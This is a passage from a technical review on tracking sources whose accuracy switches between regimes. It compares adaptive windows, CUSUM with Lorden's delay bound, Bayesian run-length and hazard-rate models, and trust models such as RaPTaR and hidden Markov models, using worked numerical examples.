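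The Bayes filter's counterpart for this task is the smoother, which computes the probability of each regime from the checks before and after the moment in question. In Pambukyan and Nersisyan's simulations, the centred window's error was 1.3 to 2 times as large as the smoother's.

Using later checks causes a delay, which is nine steps for a centred window of 19. Waiting doesn't help at s = 1/2, where later checks are as uninformative as earlier ones.

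### Estimating κ and reading the result

A designer can estimate κ from a trial period before building a tracker:

1. Check every answer for a while, even if only a fraction will be checked later. Sparse checks can skip over whole regimes.
2. Find the accuracy in each regime. Use known causes or a centred window to divide the record into regimes, then calculate the gap Δ and the average noise variance σ².
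3. Count the switches and divide by the number of steps to get s.
4. Calculate κ = sσ²/Δ², then adjust it for the number of checks planned for actual use.
5. Look for a schedule or another observable cause. If one predicts the switches, κ overstates the difficulty.

A trial might have 5,000 checks and 40 switches, with a source that is right 88% of the time in one regime and 62% in the other. The switch rate is 0.008, give or take a sixth because there are only 40 switches. The noise variance is 0.171 and the gap is 0.26, so the resolution time is 2.5 checks and κ is 0.02. An ideal tracker should have an error of a little over 11%. If the budget later allows only every tenth answer to be checked, κ rises to about 0.19, and the error will be between 23% and 32%.

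As a rough guide for two equally common regimes, tracking works well when κ is below 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.1 it still helps, but the verdict can be wrong up to a quarter of the time. Above about 0.3, even the Bayes filter does little better than using the latest check alone. The designer then has to check more answers per step, wait for later checks, or accept the average reliability.

Counting switches works least well where the answer matters most. A regime that lasts only two or three checks can disappear when the designer divides up the record, so the count is too low and κ looks too favorable. The correlation between checks offers a test that does not require such a division. For two equally common regimes with random switching, the correlation between checks k steps apart is

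r_k = (Δ²/4)(1 − 2s)^k / v

where v is the overall variance of the checks, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for our source. At s = 0.01, the correlation is 0.118 for neighboring checks and 0.115 for checks two steps apart. At s = 0.2, it falls from 0.072 to 0.043. At s = 1/2, it is zero at every distance. If the source alternates, the correlation changes sign from one distance to the next.

The correlations are small even when tracking works well, because single checks are very noisy. The standard error of an estimated correlation is about 1/√n for n checks, so a correlation of 0.072 needs nearly 800 checks to be two standard errors above zero. A correlation near zero after only a hundred checks is no evidence that the source can't be tracked.

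## Adjusting the window when the switching rate is unknown

In our example, the best fixed window ranges from nineteen checks down to two, depending on the switch rate. A designer who doesn't know the rate, or expects it to vary, can use the recent data to set the window. Some methods start with the newest data and lengthen the window for as long as the older data look the same. Others test for a switch and discard the old data when the test signals one. Both kinds need enough evidence of a change, and collecting it can take longer than the regime lasts.

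### Comparing windows of doubling length

The algorithm of Mazzetto and colleagues needs at least three sources that answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each time a new item arrives, it goes through these steps:

1. Start with a window that contains only the newest item.
2. Calculate the agreement figure C_ij for every pair of sources, both in this window and in one twice as long.
3. Find the pair whose figure differs most between the two windows.
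4. If that difference is within a threshold, adopt the longer window and return to step 2, unless the record or the list of permitted lengths has run out.
5. If the difference exceeds the threshold, stop and keep the shorter window.
6. Convert the agreement figures from the chosen window into accuracies with the three-source formula. For each source, use the pair of other sources whose agreement figure is furthest from zero. If even that figure is zero, set the accuracy to 1/2.

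The threshold for comparing a window of r items with one of 2r items is

A(2β/√r + √(1/(2r))), where A = √(2 ln((2m − 1)n(n − 1)/δ))

Here n is the number of sources, m is the number of permitted window lengths, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure at a given step. The first term in the bracket adds a margin, and a larger β makes the algorithm slower to react. The second term allows for chance differences between the two windows.

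Mazzetto and colleagues used 20 window lengths, from 1 to 524,288, and set β and δ to 0.1. With three sources, A is 3.94 and the threshold is about 3.57/√r. The threshold exceeds 1 for windows of up to eight items, but the difference between the two figures can never exceed 1, so the algorithm always uses at least 16 items once it has them, however fast the sources change.

### What the guarantee covers

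With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the estimated accuracies is at most a constant times

min over r of [ √(ln(nm/δ)/r) + total change in accuracy over the last r items ]

The first term is the error from noise in a window of r items, and the second is the error from outdated items. The algorithm does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which window minimizes this sum. It needs the assumptions behind the agreement formula, but none about how often or how much the accuracies change.

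When a source switches rarely, the second term is zero for any window that starts after the last switch, so the algorithm does about as well as if it had been given the time of that switch. But if the source switches every few items, even a short window contains several switches. The sum is then large for every r, so coming close to its minimum does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

The constant is also too large for the guarantee to serve as a margin of error. It is proportional to (β + 1/β)/τ², where τ is how far every source's accuracy exceeds one half. With the published settings, the exact version of the bound is above 1 even for three sources that are always 90% accurate and a full window of 524,288 items. Every possible estimate satisfies a bound above 1, so evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments.

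The failure probability applies to each step separately. With δ = 0.1, the estimate may break the bound at up to a tenth of the steps, but each failure eventually ends because old items leave even the longest window.

### Tests on simulated and real sources

Mazzetto and colleagues first simulated three sources. At any time, two were 90% accurate and one was 60% accurate. A different source was the weak one in each of three blocks of 5,000, 10,000 and 5,000 items. The algorithm shortened its window after each change and recovered good estimates after a delay.

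The estimates also fluctuated in the middle of a block, because a window that doubles can include items from the previous block. For example, when the window grows from 4,096 to 8,192 items, the threshold allows about 950 items from before the switch, or 12% of the new window.

A second test used video of a tennis match, with six sources that labeled each frame as showing a rally or not. Mazzetto and colleagues tested the algorithm on the original data and on a version in which the sources' names were shuffled with probability 0.001 at each frame. In the shuffled version, a name referred to the same source for 1,000 frames on average before its accuracy suddenly changed. Over 30 runs, the algorithm was about as accurate as the best fixed window, and it chose shorter windows when the names were shuffled. Without shuffling, a long fixed window also did well because a few sources stayed accurate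 throughout, so only the artificial switches made the test hard.

The clearest figures come from a test with photographs of animals, in which the mix of species changed every 4,000 images.

| Window | Accuracy of the combined labels |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 62.5% |
| 2 images | 57.2% |
| 128 images | 59.9% |
| 1,024 images, the best fixed length | 62.3% |
| All past images | 55.5% |
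| None, a simple majority vote | 60.6% |

The algorithm's lead over the best fixed window is well within the margin of error. But finding that window required the correct labels, which a user of this method doesn't have, and most other window lengths did worse than a simple majority vote.

### How long a switch goes unseen

Suppose two sources stay at 90% while a third falls from 90% to 60%. The third source's agreement figure with each of the others then falls by 0.48, from 0.64 to 0.16. The difference between the figures for a window and one twice as long is half the difference between the newer and older halves of the longer window, so the expected difference can't exceed 0.24. The table gives the number of new items at which the expected difference first crosses the threshold.

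| Windows compared | Threshold | New items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 256 | 0.316 | never reached |
| 256 and 512 | 0.223 | 239 |
| 512 and 1,024 | 0.158 | 337 |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 0.112 | 477 |

The algorithm therefore reacts after roughly 240 items, though chance can shift this by about 40 items either way. If it was using a window of 4,096 items, its estimate for the third source stays near 88% until then and drops at once to about 62%. It takes just as long to react to a recovery, because the agreement figure rises by as much as it fell.

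In the simulated test, 240 items were a small part of each block. But if every regime lasted 100 items, the expected difference would never cross the threshold, so the window would keep growing and the estimate would settle at 75%, the source's long-run average. Even in the shuffled tennis test, about a fifth of the stretches between shuffles were shorter than 240 frames.

The reaction would be even slower with a higher β or less accurate sources. Setting β to 0.41, the value that gives the best theoretical guarantee, raises the delay to about 800 items. Higher values of β reduced accuracy in the shuffled video tests. If the other two sources were right only 60% of the time, the agreement figure would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, and the delay would be about 3,800 items.

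Part of this delay comes from using agreement instead of direct checks. The same comparison of doubling windows would detect the fall after about 125 checks if it were applied to direct checks of a single source.

### Two related methods

Bifet and Gavaldà published ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007. As *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes it, ADWIN adds each new observation to its window and then tests every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by too much, it shortens the window. It works directly on a stream of numbers, such as a record of ones and zeros. *Exploiting a Stimuli Encoding Scheme of Spiking Neural Networks for Stream Learning* (2019) uses ADWIN because it works with any learning algorithm, needs little time and memory, and has bounds on its rates of false alarms and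 missed changes.

Han and colleagues also use direct measurements, in this case a model's errors on recent data. For each window length, they calculate an allowance for noise and an estimate of bias. The bias estimate is the largest gap between the window's average error and that of any shorter window, after subtracting both windows' noise allowances. They then choose the length with the smallest sum of noise and bias. They compare all the lengths before choosing, whereas Mazzetto and colleagues stop at the first suspicious difference.

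Under steady drift, this choice achieves the best possible rate of error even when the drift's speed is unknown. After a switch, it does about as well as averaging only the data since then, up to a logarithmic factor. But the noise allowances are conservative. With a failure probability of 10%, if our source switched to its bad regime after 10,000 checks in its good one, the method would start to shorten its window only after about 300 checks in the bad regime.

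### Watching for a switch with CUSUM

The second family keeps a running score of the evidence for a switch. The best-known score is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, give it in this form:

C_n = max(C_(n−1), 0) + ln(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n))

Here f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the latest check x_n before and after the switch. The method raises an alarm when C_n reaches a threshold b.

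In the score for detecting a fall in our source's reliability, a wrong answer adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 and a correct one adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. The maximum in the formula resets a negative score to zero before the next check. If the checks are correct, wrong, correct and wrong, the score is therefore −0.41, 1.39, 0.98 and then 2.37. Without the reset, a long good regime would build up a large negative score, and evidence of a fall would first have to cancel it.

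After an alarm, the tracker discards the old data and starts again. For a source with two known regimes, it can switch to a second score to detect recovery, adding 0.41 for a correct answer and subtracting 1.39 for a wrong one. *gridcp* (2026) notes that restarting is the usual way to extend a method for detecting a single switch to many switches. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) points out that when a process can recover, what matters is whether it is in its good state now, not whether it has ever left it.

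### Lorden's bound

A lower threshold detects switches sooner but raises more false alarms. In 1971, Gary Lorden made this tradeoff precise. Let γ be the average number of checks between false alarms when nothing has changed. Measure the detection delay in the worst case, over all possible times of the switch and all possible records before it. For large γ, no method can then have a delay much below

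ln γ / D

D is the average evidence per check after the switch, in the same units as the CUSUM score. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound intuitively. A detector allowed only one false alarm per γ observations has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it stops, and each observation supplies D units. The paper applies this to detecting when a language model starts to make things up, where each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

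Each check of our source gives far less evidence. D is 0.311 after a fall and 0.226 after a recovery, as in the error formula for the Bayes filter. With one false alarm per 1,000 checks, ln γ is 6.9, so the bound is about 22 checks for a fall and 31 for a recovery.

A recovery takes longer to notice than a fall because the good regime mostly produces correct answers, which are weaker evidence than wrong ones. With a threshold of 6.9, five wrong answers in a row are enough to report a fall, but reporting a recovery takes at least 18 correct ones.

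### False alarms against delay

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) stresses that Lorden's result is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, it is still fairly inaccurate for our source. A simplified CUSUM with whole numbers shows this. To detect a fall in reliability, it adds 3 to the score for each wrong answer and subtracts 1 for each correct one, but the score never drops below zero. The averages below are exact for this rule if the score is zero when the fall happens.

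| Alarm at a score of | Checks between false alarms | Average delay after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 211 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 949 | 14.4 |
| 13 | 4,294 | 19.3 |

At about one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the actual delay is 14 checks, while the formula predicts 22. The formula does correctly predict how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Each increase of three in the alarm score makes false alarms about 4.5 times as rare and adds four to five checks to the delay, close to the formula's prediction of ln(4.5)/0.311 = 4.8. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the same pattern in general, with the delay growing linearly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, at a slope of 1/D.

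Detecting a recovery uses the reverse scoring, in which a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 3. An alarm at 14 gives one false alarm per 1,175 checks and an average delay of 22 checks. These delays are averages for the least favorable starting score. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic for this reason, since a few chance answers just before the switch can raise the score and shorten the delay.

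The designer must still decide how many false alarms are acceptable. With these two rules, a false alarm in the good regime makes the tracker wrongly distrust the source for about 22 checks, until the recovery rule corrects it. A high alarm score is reasonable when switches are rare. If the source switches often, late detection causes most of the errors, so a lower score is better.

### When regimes last twenty steps

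At s = 0.05, regimes last 20 steps on average, which is less than either of Lorden's figures. The whole-number rules are faster than you would expect from those figures, but many regimes still end before the alarm. Starting from a score of zero, the fall rule with an alarm at 10 catches 55% of the bad regimes before they end. The recovery rule with an alarm at 14 catches 37% of the good ones.

A late alarm can also do more harm than a missed one. If the tracker reports a fall in reliability just before the source recovers, its verdict will be wrong when the good regime begins and may stay wrong until that regime ends. By a rough calculation, a tracker with these two rules would be wrong more than a third of the time, compared with 24% for a fixed window of seven checks at this switch rate.

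The problem is the strict limit on false alarms. With about 50 switches per 1,000 checks, it makes little sense to miss half of them to avoid a single false alarm in that time. Lower alarm scores would help, but choosing them well requires a rough idea of the switch rate, which the designer lacks.

### Planning for the wrong accuracies

CUSUM is fast because it uses the accuracies of both regimes, but it can fail badly if either accuracy is wrong. If the designer expects a fall to 60% but reliability falls only to 80%, the average change in the score is 0.8 × (−0.41) + 0.2 × 1.39 = −0.05 per check. The score then tends to drift down, and any alarm is due to chance. It tends to drift up only if reliability is below the balance point of 77.4%.

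The remedy is to design the score for the smallest fall that matters. By the ln γ/D calculation, a score designed for a fall to 75% needs about 75 checks to detect that fall, while one designed for a fall to 60% needs about 163 to detect the same fall. If reliability falls to 60%, the score designed for 75% needs 27 checks instead of 22, only five more. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) extends this idea to whole families of possible distributions and puts an upper limit on the extra delay.

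The designer may not need to assume an error rate for the bad regime. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) constructs a detector that reports when the average of a bounded quantity rises above a given level. If we apply it to our source's error rate with a level of 10%, the delay per unit of ln γ approaches 1/0.311, the same as for a CUSUM designed for the new error rate. This holds only when false alarms are very rare, and the designer still has to know how reliable the source is in the good regime.

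### Repeated switches and mixed data

Much of the classical theory concerns a single switch, after which the new regime lasts forever. Evidence of the switch then keeps accumulating, so a good detector eventually picks it up. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how the problem changes when a detector must handle many switches.

Huang and Veeravalli note that a CUSUM with a constant threshold will almost certainly raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. They increase the threshold with the logarithm of time to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. With a level of 10% and one of their settings, the threshold after 1,000 checks is 16.6 instead of 6.9. Dividing this threshold by D gives a delay of about 53 checks for a fall and 73 for a recovery. They also prove that, with fixed error limits, every method's delay must increase with the logarithm of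 the total running time.

When the detector has to learn the old regime's reliability from the data, missing one switch also makes the next harder to detect, as Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) show in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*. Suppose our source is good for 100 checks and then bad for 100, and the detector misses the fall. Its estimate of the old regime's reliability is now an average of 75%. When the source recovers, the apparent jump is from 75% to 90%, half its true size. The required number of checks is inversely proportional to the square of the jump, so the detector needs about four times as many.

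A CUSUM with known accuracies doesn't have this problem. If it misses a short bad regime, its score soon returns to zero, and its classification of the source is correct again as soon as the source recovers.

Gafni and colleagues propose a detector called Anytime Tracking CUSUM for cases where the accuracies are unknown. Since its last restart, it considers every point at which the record could be split in two. For parts with n₁ and n₂ checks and averages x̄₁ and x̄₂, it calculates

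√(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / σ

It raises an alarm when the largest of these values exceeds a threshold that grows slowly with time, then restarts from the latest observation. Between alarms, its estimate is the average since the last restart. For a record of ones and zeros, σ can be 0.5.

This detector would flag a fall in our source's reliability after about 180 checks, given a false-alarm setting of 0.1 and 10,000 earlier checks from the good regime. If the record began with one good and one bad regime of equal length, each would have to last about 250 checks for the expected statistic to reach the threshold.

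The restart also discards the checks from the new regime that triggered the alarm. The tracker therefore reacts slowly and then has to estimate the new reliability almost from scratch. Keeping the newer part of the split would avoid this, although the detector's guarantees might need a new proof.

Gafni and colleagues prove that missed switches can do only limited harm to the detector's performance. The detector keeps old data after a missed switch only if the evidence for that switch was weak, and they show that the resulting loss grows at most logarithmically with the time since the last restart. In one simulation with five switches, the detector missed the second and third but still caught a later one. On a record of processor use in a cloud computing system, the detector had a lower total squared error than a sliding window and an exponential average, both tuned in advance.

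Under their lower bound, every method's worst-case total squared error over T steps with S switches is at least proportional to σ²(S + 1) ln(T/(S + 1)). The average error per step approaches zero as T grows if the number of switches stays fixed, but not if switches keep coming at a constant rate, because S then grows in proportion to T.

This penalty remains even when the learner can recognize old regimes. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies sources that return to a few earlier values. Its lower bound still contains a term that grows with the number of switches, because the learner has to detect each switch before it can reuse earlier data.

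### Which method to use

The table compares how long each method takes to react when our source's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% after a long good regime. Except for CUSUM, the figures use expected values in place of the random averages and assume a failure or false-alarm setting of 10%. For methods whose threshold depends on the length of the record, the good regime lasted 10,000 checks. The generalized likelihood ratio test is a version of CUSUM that Huang and Veeravalli analyze for unknown accuracies.

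| Method | What the designer must supply | Observations before it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, whole-number rule | Both accuracies and an alarm score | 14 |
| Doubling windows, direct checks | An acceptable failure rate | 125 |
| Anytime Tracking CUSUM | A limit on the noise | 180 |
| Doubling windows, agreement | Three or more independent sources, all better than chance | 240 |
| Rolling window of Han and colleagues | The range of the data | 300 |
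| Generalized likelihood ratio test | A limit on the noise | 400 |

These methods have different guarantees: doubling windows may fail at a tenth of the steps, whereas the last test has at most a 10% chance of raising any false alarm during the whole run. The thresholds come from worst-case proofs, so a designer with realistic test data could probably lower them. But the gap between the first row and the rest is mostly due to knowing the two accuracies. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) gives a delay proportional to the resolution time multiplied by the logarithm of the time of the switch. For our source, the resolution time is only 1.8 checks, so most of the delay in the lower rows comes from the constants and logarithms.

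If both accuracies are known from a trial period, CUSUM is the better choice, and the Bayes filter is an alternative if the switch rate is roughly known too. Doubling windows are better when the accuracies could take any value or drift as well as switch, or when nobody can check the answers. Both kinds of method can track a source whose regimes last thousands of steps.

The two families also fail in different ways when regimes are short. A designer can inspect a detector's record of alarms. If the gaps between alarms are only two or three times the expected delay, the tracker's verdicts are out of date much of the time, and it has probably missed some regimes. If the accuracy between alarms is about 80% when the designer planned for 90% and 60%, either the planned accuracies are wrong or the detector is missing switches.

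An adaptive window gives no such warning. When regimes are too short for it to detect, it grows to its full length and its estimate stays at 75%, as it would for a source that never changes. The correlation test for fast switching can distinguish these two cases, and needs about 290 checks for our source at s = 0.01. A positive correlation would show that the window is averaging over several regimes, but not which regime the source is in now.

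## Modelling how regimes switch and return

After a switch, an adaptive window or a switch detector discards old data and starts again. It doesn't predict when the next switch will come, and it relearns a returning regime from scratch. A tracker that models the switching can use information about both the timing of switches and earlier regimes. The Bayes filter already does this for two regimes with known accuracies and a known switch rate, but a designer often knows less than that.

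### Tracking the time since the last switch

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, don't assume that the accuracies are known. Their algorithm stores a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last switch. Each run length has its own estimate of reliability, based only on the checks since that switch. With each new check, the algorithm goes through these steps:

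1. Each run continues with probability 1 − s. The remaining probability goes to a new run that starts with this check.
2. Multiply the probability of each run by the probability that the run gave to the check's result.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The forecast for the next check averages the forecasts of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose our source has just got nine of ten checks right in one regime, and its next three answers are wrong, wrong and correct. Let s be 0.05, and let the accuracy of a new regime be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If a run has c correct answers in n checks and continues, the next answer is correct with probability (c + 1)/(n + 2). A wrong answer therefore has probability 2/12 if the old run continues and 1/2 if a new one starts. After the first wrong answer, the weights are 0.95 × 2/12 = 0.158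 for the old run and 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025 for a new one, which normalise to 86% and 14%.

| Latest check | No switch | Switch before 1st new check | Before 2nd | Before 3rd | Any switch, if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 86% | 14% | | | 3% |
| Wrong | 63% | 29% | 8% | | 10% |
| Correct | 78% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After the third check, the forecast for the next answer is 67%, while the plain average of all thirteen checks is 77%. The algorithm has lowered its estimate without determining whether a switch took place.

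The last column shows how the assumed switch rate affects the result. After two wrong answers, the probability of a switch is 37% with s = 0.05 but 10% with s = 0.01. More evidence reduces this difference. After a long good regime, about 15 checks, nine of them correct, make a switch more likely than not even at s = 0.01. That is close to the 14 checks CUSUM needed, although CUSUM was given both accuracies and this algorithm was given only the switch rate.

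The list of run lengths grows by one with every check. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps the average number to update per check near the typical length of a regime. They demonstrated the algorithm on measurements taken while drilling a well, on share prices and on the dates of mining disasters. In the drilling data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the measurements jumped. Adams and MacKay set the average regime length by hand, at 250 observations for the drilling and share-price data and 1,000 weeks for the mining disasters, and did not compare their results with those of another method.

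### Learning the switch rate

Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, point out that predictions can depend strongly on the assumed switch rate. They extend the model to infer the rate from the same data.

For example, a tracker can compare two candidate rates by running one Bayes filter with s = 0.01 and another with s = 0.2. After each check, it multiplies each filter's weight by the probability that filter gave to the result. The five checks in the earlier Bayes filter example were three correct, then one wrong, then one correct. The slow filter gives this sequence a probability of 0.059 and the fast one 0.069. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, the fast one now has a probability of 54%, so the five checks provide almost no information about the rate.

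A model learns the switch rate s slowly because only switches carry much information about how often they happen. The number of switches in n steps averages ns and typically varies by about √(ns) when s is small, so the relative error is about one over the square root of the number of switches, as given earlier. A record of 200 steps at s = 0.05 and one of 2,000 steps at s = 0.005 both contain about ten switches, and both give the rate to within about 32%. More checks inside a regime improve the estimate of its accuracy and help to date the switches, but they don't add any switches. Even a long record with no switches gives only an upper limit on s, about 3/n with 95% confidence.

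The switch rate can also change. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* models people who predict which of two sources will produce the next tone, where each tone indicates the correct source 80% of the time. The model learns the switch rate but assumes the rate has a small, fixed chance of changing on each trial. Older switches gradually lose their influence, so the precision of the estimate is limited by the last few dozen switches.

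### Noise or change

A run of surprising feedback can mean that the source is erratic or that it has changed. A learner should lower its learning rate if the source is erratic, because each observation is less informative about the true value, and raise it if the source has changed, because old observations no longer apply.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for following a drifting quantity through noise, shows both effects in one formula. Its learning rate is the fraction of each prediction error that it adds to its estimate:

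α = (w + v)/(w + v + σ²)

Here w is the filter's uncertainty about the current value, v is the variance of the change per step (the volatility), and σ² is the variance of the noise (the stochasticity). If v and σ² stay the same, α settles at a constant value.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Volatility 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The learner cannot tell which row or column it is in from the size of the surprises alone. The difference between two successive observations has a variance of v + 2σ², which is 2.5 both for v = 0.5 with σ² = 1 and for v = 1.5 with σ² = 0.5. But the right learning rate is 0.50 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. The learner can distinguish the two cases by the order of the observations. Noise tends to reverse itself at the next step, while a change persists, so successive differences have a covariance of −σ²,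 which is −1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a model that estimates v and σ² at once. It runs a Kalman filter for each of many candidate pairs of values and gives more weight to the pairs that predict well. Piray and Daw then disabled one half of the model at a time. When the model could not infer noise, it attributed noise to change and raised its learning rate when it should have lowered it. It made the opposite error when it could not infer change.

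The evidence for the model comes mostly from simulations of earlier experiments. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Rats that then heard a few tones without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In the model, they learn faster because their estimate of volatility is higher. In another type of experiment, a cue brings a reward either every time or only half the time. When the rewards stop, animals stop responding sooner if the reward used to come every time. The model explains this because irregular rewards raise its estimate of noise. A model that infers only volatility predicts the reverse.

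The most specific support for the model comes from rats with damage to part of the amygdala. After a change in the task, healthy rats learned faster, but these rats learned more slowly, as the model does when it can't infer volatility. The evidence on anxiety is more mixed. Piray and Daw argue that anxious people underestimate noise and should therefore generally have higher learning rates. A study of 122 people fits this, but another found no significant overall effect.

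None of these experiments varied noise and volatility independently. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* describes a task that does. People move a bucket to catch coins from an invisible bird under all four combinations of high and low noise and volatility. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, also test both, and note that there was less evidence that people respond sensibly to noise than to volatility.

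The separation is even harder for a record of right and wrong answers. Piray and Daw note that the variance of a binary outcome depends only on its mean, so an experimenter can't add noise without changing the mean. A tracker has to rely on the correlation between checks, which takes hundreds of checks to measure.

Graded feedback can reveal a switch much faster. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a learning rate of Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, where Ω is the probability that a switch has just happened and τ is the rate that would be right if there had been no switch. In its task, outcomes lie between 0 and 300. Suppose predictions typically miss by 25, switches have a probability of 0.1 and τ is 0.2. A miss of 25 then gives Ω = 0.04 and a learning rate of 0.23, while a miss of 75 gives Ω = 0.68 and a learning rate of 0.74. A single check of our source cannot have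 such a large effect, because a wrong answer is only four times as likely in the bad regime as in the good one.

### Recognizing a regime that returns

Adams and MacKay assume that each new regime is unrelated to earlier ones. If a source keeps returning to the same few regimes, a tracker can store them and then only has to identify which one is active. For our source, estimating an accuracy of 60% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 96 checks. If the tracker has stored 90% and 60% as the only possible accuracies, fifteen checks identify an uninterrupted regime correctly 93% of the time.

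Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, apply this to networks of programs that choose partners for tasks, such as traders in an online market. Their method, RaPTaR, supplies data to an existing formula for estimating how trustworthy a partner is. It assumes that partners belong to known groups whose members all change at the same time, and works as follows:

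1. Collect recent outcomes for a group and test whether any split of the record separates two different distributions, starting with the newest split.
2. If one does, remove the older part and compare its average with the stored regimes. If the average is within 0.1 of a stored regime, treat it as that regime. Otherwise store it as a new one.
3. Record which regime followed which, and how long the earlier one lasted.
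4. Forecast the group's behaviour by weighting the regimes by how often they followed the present one after a similar time. One of the possible successors is an unknown regime.

Player and Griffiths simulated three groups whose behaviour mostly followed repeating patterns. They report that RaPTaR raised the average outcome by 2% to 5% compared with fixed windows and exponential averages. With one trust formula, in a network of 20 programs, the average outcome was 0.599 with RaPTaR, 0.578 with the best exponential average and 0.564 with a window of 50. With another formula, RaPTaR and the best exponential average tied at 0.621.

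It is unclear how much of the gain comes from remembering regimes. In those comparisons, the exponential average did best at the fastest of the three forgetting rates tested, so a faster one might have done better. RaPTaR also tended to do best when its test required very little evidence of a change, which keeps its window short. Its advantage shrank when behaviour changed at random, which suggests that prediction helps with repeating patterns. Running RaPTaR without the predictive step would test this more directly.

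RaPTaR's settings would also need to change for a record of ones and zeros. It can store a regime after only three outcomes. The average of three checks of our source has a standard error of about 0.23, much larger than the tolerance of 0.1, so the tracker would often store regimes that don't exist.

### Trust models with hidden states

A hidden Markov model is a more systematic way to store regimes. It has the same structure as the two-state chain, but it learns the accuracies and switching probabilities from the record, and it can have more than two states. One early trust model of this kind has a trustworthy, a neutral and an untrustworthy state.

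*Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) compares such a model and RaPTaR with a much simpler method. The simpler method applies the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that checks for a drop below a source's own average, and stops using any source that triggers it. In the simulations, a program chose among ten sources, of which 20% to 80% changed between good and bad behaviour in one of five ways. The paper measures the share of interactions that had failed by the time the program reached 500 successes.

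The simple method did significantly better than RaPTaR in 18 of the 20 settings and tied in the other two. It beat the hidden Markov model in ten settings and tied in the rest. The table gives the failure rates when sources alternated periodically, the case where stored regimes should be most useful.

| Method | 20% of sources changing | 80% of sources changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past outcomes | 16.7% | 31.8% |
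| Page-Hinkley test | 16.9% | 31.9% |
| Exponential average | 18.2% | 32.2% |
| Hidden Markov model | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| RaPTaR, best of three settings | 19.8% | 33.8% |

Even a plain average of all past outcomes did better than both methods that model regimes. But the test measures how well a program chooses among sources, not how well it tracks one. A program with ten sources can leave a doubtful one for a steady one, so it has little need to recognize a recovery, and it gathers little data on the sources it avoids. The hidden Markov model had only about ten outcomes per source for its initial training. Parhizkar and colleagues also describe no groups whose data RaPTaR could pool. They note that earlier results in favor of hidden Markov models came partly from tests with a single source. The case for modelling regimes is stronger for a robot with only one reward sensor.

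### An adviser whose quality changes

The trust models above learn from the outcome of each interaction. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) consider an agent that receives advice about which action to take but never learns directly whether the advice was good. The agent cannot see everything about its situation, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. Asmar and Kochenderfer add the adviser's quality to this hidden state, and one update revises the agent's beliefs about both its situation and the adviser's quality.

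The adviser recommends action a in state x with a probability proportional to exp(λQ(x, a)), where Q is the long-run value of the action and λ measures the adviser's quality. If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 picks at random. With λ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and with λ = 5 the adviser almost always picks the best action. The agent considers five possible values of λ: 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. One version of the agent assumes that λ never changes, while the other assumes that at each step it has a 0.05 probability of switching to one of the other four values, each equally likely.

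The table gives average rewards in RockSample, a simulated task in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. The adviser's quality stayed the same throughout.

| Adviser's true λ | No advice | Agent assumes λ = 5 | Agent infers λ, no switching | Agent infers λ, switch rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 15.0 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

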